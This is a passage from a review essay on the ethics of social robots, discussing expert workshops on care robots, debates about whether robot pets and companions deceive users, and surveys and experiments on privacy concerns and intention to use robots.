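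The paper recommends involving nurses, doctors and users in design, and keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person supervises or shares in the machine's decisions. It also presents PRINTEPS, a Japanese platform for combining robots and software. In one classroom application, Nao taught, a robot called Sota checked progress and a robot arm called Jaco2 drew the students' interest. These measures might produce more useful robots, but they would not necessarily protect jobs, because one carer could supervise ten robots and still be in the loop.

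### Company and isolation

Some participants in Yokohama doubted the organisers' warning about lost human contact. They reasoned that robots would not drastically reduce contact, because robots dealt with one person at a time and coped badly with groups, while much of social life involves several people. But Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude from this that robots are more likely to replace one-to-one contact. In elderly care, this is often the contact that matters. Leineweber and colleagues point out that even dressing a resident can be an occasion for company.

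The Robohub report gives the example of a Japanese daughter or daughter-in-law who looks after an older relative. A robot could give her more free time, but her relative might then have less human company.

Robots can also bring people together, depending on their design. The authors give the example of a child with autism who might socialise with a robot instead of with other children. If the robot keeps telling him to ask his classmate or teacher, he may learn that asking people gets him what he wants better than asking the "dumb" robot. Similarly, Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals had autistic children build and program LEGO robots in activities meant to encourage social behaviour. They still warn that therapy robots may isolate such children, but part of this warning rests on research into screens, which is weak evidence about robots without them.

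Whether a robot reduces older people's human contact depends largely on how much company they would have without it. Leineweber and colleagues quote an argument from the pandemic that a sociable robot takes no company away from someone who would otherwise be alone. This argument is convincing as long as nobody uses the robot as a reason to visit less. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite studies in which Paro benefited older people, but admit that evidence on long-term effects is lacking.

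Participants noted that researchers knew little about how middle-aged people see robots or how attitudes change over time. They also discussed age limits for using robots. After hearing about a Japanese experiment in which children repeatedly beat up a robot in a shopping mall, they wanted to teach the public how to treat robots. One participant worried that social pressure to control one's emotions might force people into robot therapy. Someone afraid of robots would then suffer whether or not they accepted the therapy. The authors conclude that patients should be able to opt out, which will help them only if human therapists are still available.

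### Uncertainty and responsibility across the themes

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues identify two meta-challenges, problems they found in all five themes. One is uncertainty, which they think lets unscrupulous people exploit legal loopholes and users' ignorance. They propose research across disciplines, more robots in schools and critical media coverage. But "uncertainty" covers rather different problems here, since participants could not agree on what privacy means, did not know which laws applied and could not predict how robots would affect jobs. Lawmakers can settle the legal question, but it will take years of data to show what happens to jobs.

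The other meta-challenge, responsibility, is more coherent, because the question in each theme is who must answer for what a robot does. The authors include credit as well as blame, for instance when a person and a robot create something together. They recommend human-centred design, clear rules for decisions and appropriate sanctions. Liability law covers only part of this, since it mostly applies after harm has occurred. For example, it does not determine who in a nursing home should notice that a resident with a robot has stopped receiving visitors.

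### Deception, which was not a theme

Other researchers have treated deception as a central problem, but it is not one of the five themes, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues do not argue in their main text that social robots deceive people. They come closest in their remarks on human-like cues, which lead people to see more agency in a robot, and on therapy agents that support a patient's flattering self-image.

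Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a person who believes a robot cares about them is deceived, whether or not anyone intended it. They compare such robots with baby dolls in dementia care. Manufacturers made the dolls as toys, but some residents believe they are real babies and give up their beds for them. Sharkey and Sharkey object only to deception with harmful effects. An older person might neglect human relationships for the robot, or relatives might visit less because they think the robot meets her need for company. People might also overestimate a robot's understanding and trust it with decisions it cannot handle, which is the overreliance that workshop participants feared.

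The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom they criticise, define deception more narrowly. For them, it requires an intention to create a false belief, and a robot's design deceives only if people take it for a real human or animal. Paro can comfort someone who knows it is a machine. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, accepts that deception can be unintended but argues that robots' displays of emotion are mostly not deceptive in an ethically troubling way. He defends this with "ethical behaviourism", the view that outward behaviour is enough to decide how to treat a robot, since we cannot inspect anyone's inner states directly. He is much more worried about what he calls betrayal, in which a robot hides what it can do, for example by looking away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

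Danaher's distinction is useful for privacy, but it does not remove the harms that Sharkey and Sharkey describe. A relative who visits less because the robot seems to care has made a harmful mistake, whatever we call the robot's behaviour. Sharkey and Sharkey would require manufacturers to prove that robots for children and vulnerable older people are beneficial before selling them, as drug companies must for medicines.

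Studies of people with dementia show why the question is difficult. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies with 558 participants. One woman appeared to check a crying robot's nappy, and some people became distressed when they could not give a meowing robot cat what it seemed to want. Others knew the robot wasn't alive. One said the "poor cat" had two broken legs, then added that it was a good job it wasn't real. The same person could regard a robot as a machine one day and an animal the next. Wang and colleagues consider deception a problem when people do not knowingly play along, but found too little evidence to say which design features cause it. Only seven studies described how staff introduced the robot, and none reported telling participants afterwards what it was.

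Since August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, by the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious. This rule does not require a robot to say that it has no feelings, and it does not cover a simple robot pet whose software is not AI. A single notice is also of little use to someone whose beliefs about the robot change from day to day.

Matthias Scheutz, who moderated the Almere workshop, had earlier proposed a legal requirement for robots to remind users continually that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and fear that it could spoil the comfort a robot pet gives. For dementia care, Wang and colleagues recommend a compromise in which staff introduce the robot in fairly neutral terms but hint at how it works, for instance by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers, without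 technical detail. If a resident later takes the robot for an animal, they say staff can go along with the belief but should not encourage it.

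## What later studies found, and how they used the workshops

### Counting what experts wrote

Fosch-Villaronga also co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* (Kapeller, Felzmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of expert opinion that followed a stricter procedure. It covers three consultations about exoskeletons and other robots that people wear to support or strengthen their movements. These took place in Portugal in 2017 (30 people), the Netherlands in 2018 (30) and Italy in 2018 (20). The participants included engineers, philosophers, lawyers, medical professionals and, in Portugal, some students.

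Participants wrote down issues individually on sticky notes. The facilitators grouped and displayed the notes, small groups chose the three issues they considered most important, and a general discussion followed. The facilitators skipped the display in Italy because time was short. The researchers then transcribed all the notes, counted how often each issue occurred and noted separately which ones the groups had chosen. They arranged the resulting twelve issues by whether each affected the wearer, the people around the wearer or society.

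This procedure corrects a weakness of the discursive summary, from which readers can't tell whether a theme came from one talkative participant or from ten. A quiet person's note counts as much as anyone else's, and the group choices separate what people mention often from what they think matters most. But the article has no table of the counts, so readers get little of this benefit. Kapeller and colleagues call access to wearable robots one of the most frequently mentioned concerns, but otherwise write "some experts" or "many experts", much as the workshop paper does. They also transcribed only the notes, so the reasons people gave in discussion are as hard to trace as in the workshop paper.

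The two groups of experts shared worries about privacy, unclear law, responsibility and patients losing human care. The wearable-robot experts also raised cost, the exploitation of workers, and pressure on disabled people to "fix" their bodies when society could build ramps instead. Some of these additional concerns come from the devices, since an exoskeleton is expensive and changes how a person walks. But social robots cost money too, yet price is not one of the workshop paper's five themes. The organisers limited this discussion too, telling participants to leave out military uses because their funder supported only peaceful research.

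### Two surveys that disagree about privacy

Neither series of meetings could show whether the public shares the experts' worries. In *The Robot Privacy Paradox*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2020) surveyed people in the United States online. They ran the survey in June 2016, before the Barcelona and Yokohama workshops. Respondents saw pictures of people with social robots, including Paro and Pepper, before answering questions. The analysis covered 480 people, who were 34 years old on average and fairly well educated. Few were familiar with social robots.

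Respondents rated their concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). The average rating was 3.72 for what manufacturers and other institutions might do with their data, 3.17 for misuse by other people, such as hacking or stalking, and 2.22 for physical privacy, which included a robot damaging or dirtying their belongings. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux warn that some questions described more extreme risks than others, so the comparison is rough.

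None of these concerns had a significant effect on whether people intended to use a robot once the statistical model accounted for expected benefits, trust, scientific interest and the attitudes of friends and family. The researchers call this the robot privacy paradox, because expected benefits outweighed privacy concerns.

The result is less paradoxical than it sounds. The survey measured benefits by asking how comfortable people would feel with a robot doing things such as housework, which is close to asking whether they would use one, and the two measures were hard to separate statistically. People with more physical privacy concerns also expected fewer benefits, so these concerns may have indirectly made them less willing to use a robot. However, this explanation doesn't work for the strongest worry, about manufacturers, which had no significant link with expected benefits.

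Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, found that privacy did matter. They recruited 341 people through social media and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Respondents watched a one-minute video of Pepper talking to people at a Swiss business school, where a person was controlling the robot from a tablet. They then rated statements about service robots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers estimated how strongly each issue predicted the intention to use such a robot:

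| Issue | Average score (1–7) | Effect on intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of workers | 5.25 | Not significant |
| Privacy and data protection | 5.09 | −0.178 |
| Responsibility | 4.62 | 0.079 |
| Trust and safety | 4.43 | 0.380 |
| Human-like social behaviour | 3.90 | 0.325 |
| Autonomy | 3.46 | Not significant |

The privacy figure means that people who were one standard deviation more reluctant to share data scored about 0.18 standard deviations lower on intention to use, with the other issues held constant. Replacement scored highest but made no significant difference to intention to use. People can believe that robots eliminate jobs and still use one, perhaps because they doubt that refusing would save anybody's job. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues rightly add that an issue can be ethically important without affecting demand. A company that considered only its customers' intentions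 would drop employment from its list of concerns, even though workers would still lose their jobs.

The scores for replacement, privacy and responsibility each come from a single statement, because the researchers deleted others that gave unreliable results. For replacement, people rated a statement that service robots would contribute to unemployment. The researchers interpret these ratings as a fear of being replaced, although the statement is a prediction about the economy.

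The problem is worse for responsibility. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues wanted to test whether people prefer a robot if the company is responsible for what the robot does, but the statement they kept was that the law and punishment should apply to robots. Someone who agrees might want to hold the company responsible or blame the robot. The small positive effect is therefore weak evidence of how customers see a company's responsibility, which was the disputed subject in the workshops.

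The privacy statement was more suitable because it was about whether people would mind giving personal information to a service robot, which is part of using one. The 2016 survey covered broader worries, such as companies selling data. This difference may be why only the Pepper survey showed an effect.

### Testing an invasive robot

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, followed their survey with an experiment. In December 2018, they randomly assigned people in the United States to read one of two descriptions of an invented companion robot called MIMO, with a final sample of 292. Both versions had the same functions, but one had a privacy certificate, complied with American and European privacy law, and stored its data locally and more securely. The other had no certificate, broke the law, was switched on by default, did extra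 analysis of users' voices and had weaker security.

People who read about the invasive MIMO scored two thirds of a point lower on a five-point scale of intention to use it, after the researchers controlled for trust, social influence, general opinions about robots and other differences. This estimate may be too low because they controlled for trust in MIMO, and invasiveness probably makes people less willing to use the robot partly by reducing their trust in it.

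The survey and the experiment can both be right because they made different comparisons. The survey compared people who worried more about robots in general with people who worried less. The experiment compared how similar groups of people responded to an invasive robot and a more private one. People who worry more might be as willing to use robots as everyone else, even if nearly everyone would avoid an invasive one. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux also think that a concrete robot gave respondents a more realistic choice. The experiment also replaced the survey's questions about benefits with one about people's general opinion of robots, which may have left more room for privacy to make a difference.

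Random assignment makes this good evidence that the description changed people's intentions. It doesn't show which part of the description changed them, and some respondents may have objected more to the product being illegal than to it being invasive. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux acknowledge that real buyers seldom get such a concise account of the privacy risks. The study also didn't require anyone to buy or live with a robot.

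The experiment is still evidence against the view of one participant in Barcelona, who thought that users would let robots collect data freely if companies were open about it. Unusually open information about an invasive robot made these respondents want it less.

### What people outside robotics raised

For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in the United States in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The interviews left more room for unexpected answers than surveys and experiments, in which people can respond only to the issues that researchers raise. The researchers described a robot with features taken from five products on sale at Amazon, and asked about seven situations, such as buying it for a child or using it for therapy. To make the robot seem real, they said they were helping a company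 develop it, and revealed the deception afterwards.

Nearly all the interviewees raised concerns about privacy or security before the interviewers mentioned either topic in the last part of the interview, although the description of a robot that recognises faces and voices may have prompted these concerns. This supports the workshop paper's emphasis on privacy better than the workshops do, because the organisers had put privacy on the workshops' agenda.

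About half the interviewees worried that people who shared a robot with them could access their data. The experts had discussed the recording of children in group therapy, but a shared home adds the risk that the robot will reveal one user's secrets to another. For example, a woman might tell the robot about an illness, and her flatmate might later ask it what she had said. The robot could reveal the illness even if both women had consented to being recorded.

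Interviewees also feared that a robot helping with homework might give false information, as chatbots do. The workshop experts understandably missed this, because they met years before chatbots made fluent but false answers a familiar problem. One interviewee trusted HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, to protect users' health data. Bell and colleagues point out that HIPAA covers a household robot only if a healthcare provider, an insurer or another organisation subject to the law supplies it. The workshop experts, by contrast, knew they were unsure which laws applied.

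The experts were far more worried than the public about a robot's mobility, which they had seen as a new privacy problem. Only a few of the interviewees were concerned about navigation and mapping, and the 2016 survey had also found little concern about physical privacy. This does not show that the experts exaggerated, because most people have never lived with such a robot. One interviewee said she wouldn't know where to begin with possible concerns until she had tried one.

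For *Who Owns The Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops at the University of Cambridge with 22 people from groups they considered under-represented in robotics. Six were visitors to a science festival, twelve were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The participants met or watched a robot that leads exercises for mental wellbeing, filled in a worksheet on ethics and discussed the subject with the researchers.

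The four academics said they would not use such a robot if their employer could see the data. They feared that an employer might make staff "perform a type of wellness" and use the robot to silence them. They trusted healthcare providers more. A participant in the earlier expert workshops had worried about social pressure to accept robot therapy, but the Cambridge group identified who might apply that pressure and what they would gain. For example, an employer could offer a stressed employee a robot coach instead of the smaller workload she needs.

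Others asked whom the robots were for. One participant at the computing conference said that a robot's conversation should be relevant to everyone, or it could "only talk about yoga and green juice". The same participant said that a robot's price affects whom it helps. A festival visitor asked why robots were always white. The Yokohama experts had discussed culture mainly as a difference between countries, but the Cambridge participants were also thinking of differences between people using the same robot.

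Some also questioned whether anyone needed a robot for this purpose. One worried that people would assume a robot should be used simply because it existed. This objection was less likely to come up at the expert workshops, where people who worked in the field were looking for ways to overcome the challenges of robots.

The researchers in the Cambridge study did not record the discussions, so they relied on notes and on what people had written. But they coded the worksheets and attributed remarks to numbered participants, which makes their themes easier to check than those of the workshop paper. Ownership of the robot was not among the six issues on the worksheet, so the participants raised that theme themselves. Many of the 22 participants had degrees, and nine reported a background in computer science, so they were not typical of the public. Much of the experts' discussion concerned care-home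 residents and children in therapy, but neither this study nor the American interviews focused on those groups.

### How researchers have cited the workshop paper

Of these six studies, only the vignette experiment and the Pepper survey cite the workshop paper. Kapeller and colleagues do not, even though Fosch-Villaronga was a co-author and the methods were similar.

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite their own workshop paper partly as background, as one of several references for the point that social robots are more mobile, more autonomous and more socially present than static devices. The experiment does not depend on the workshops for this point, which the other references support equally well. Bell and colleagues later cited the experiment for the point that social robots are more mobile, although few of their own interviewees were worried about mobility.

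The experiment's literature review also uses the workshop paper as a list of issues for further research, together with the wearable-robot consultations and a workshop on privacy-sensitive robotics. This use suits the workshop paper, which set out to give an overview. However, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux summarise the three sources together and include deception among the results, so a reader could easily think that deception was a theme of Fosch-Villaronga's workshops, when it came from elsewhere.

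In their Pepper survey, Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues cite the workshop paper for the statement that privacy, security, liability, dehumanisation and unemployment are among the main concerns "users may have". The paper recorded experts' views, so it cannot support a claim about users, even one softened by "may". The error does little harm here because the researchers went on to question potential users themselves, adapting their questions from other works. Their own results on unemployment and privacy support the statement better than the workshop paper does. However, respondents rated issues that the researchers had selected, and might have named different ones if asked openly.

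Bell and colleagues cite a related 2018 paper by Fosch-Villaronga, Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz, *Did I tell you my new therapist is a robot?*, on the ethical, legal and societal issues of healthcare robots. They use it to argue that policies are likely to fail if they ignore the context in which people use a robot. This is a reasonable way to cite legal scholars, because readers can judge the argument without knowing how many people agree with it. Axelsson and colleagues also cite other work by Fosch-Villaronga, on how hard it is to make AI systems forget personal data.

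There is no documented case of a lawmaker, regulator or standards body using the workshop paper. Similarities between the participants' proposals and later EU rules are weak evidence of influence, because some of the ideas had come from European policy through the organisers' booklet.
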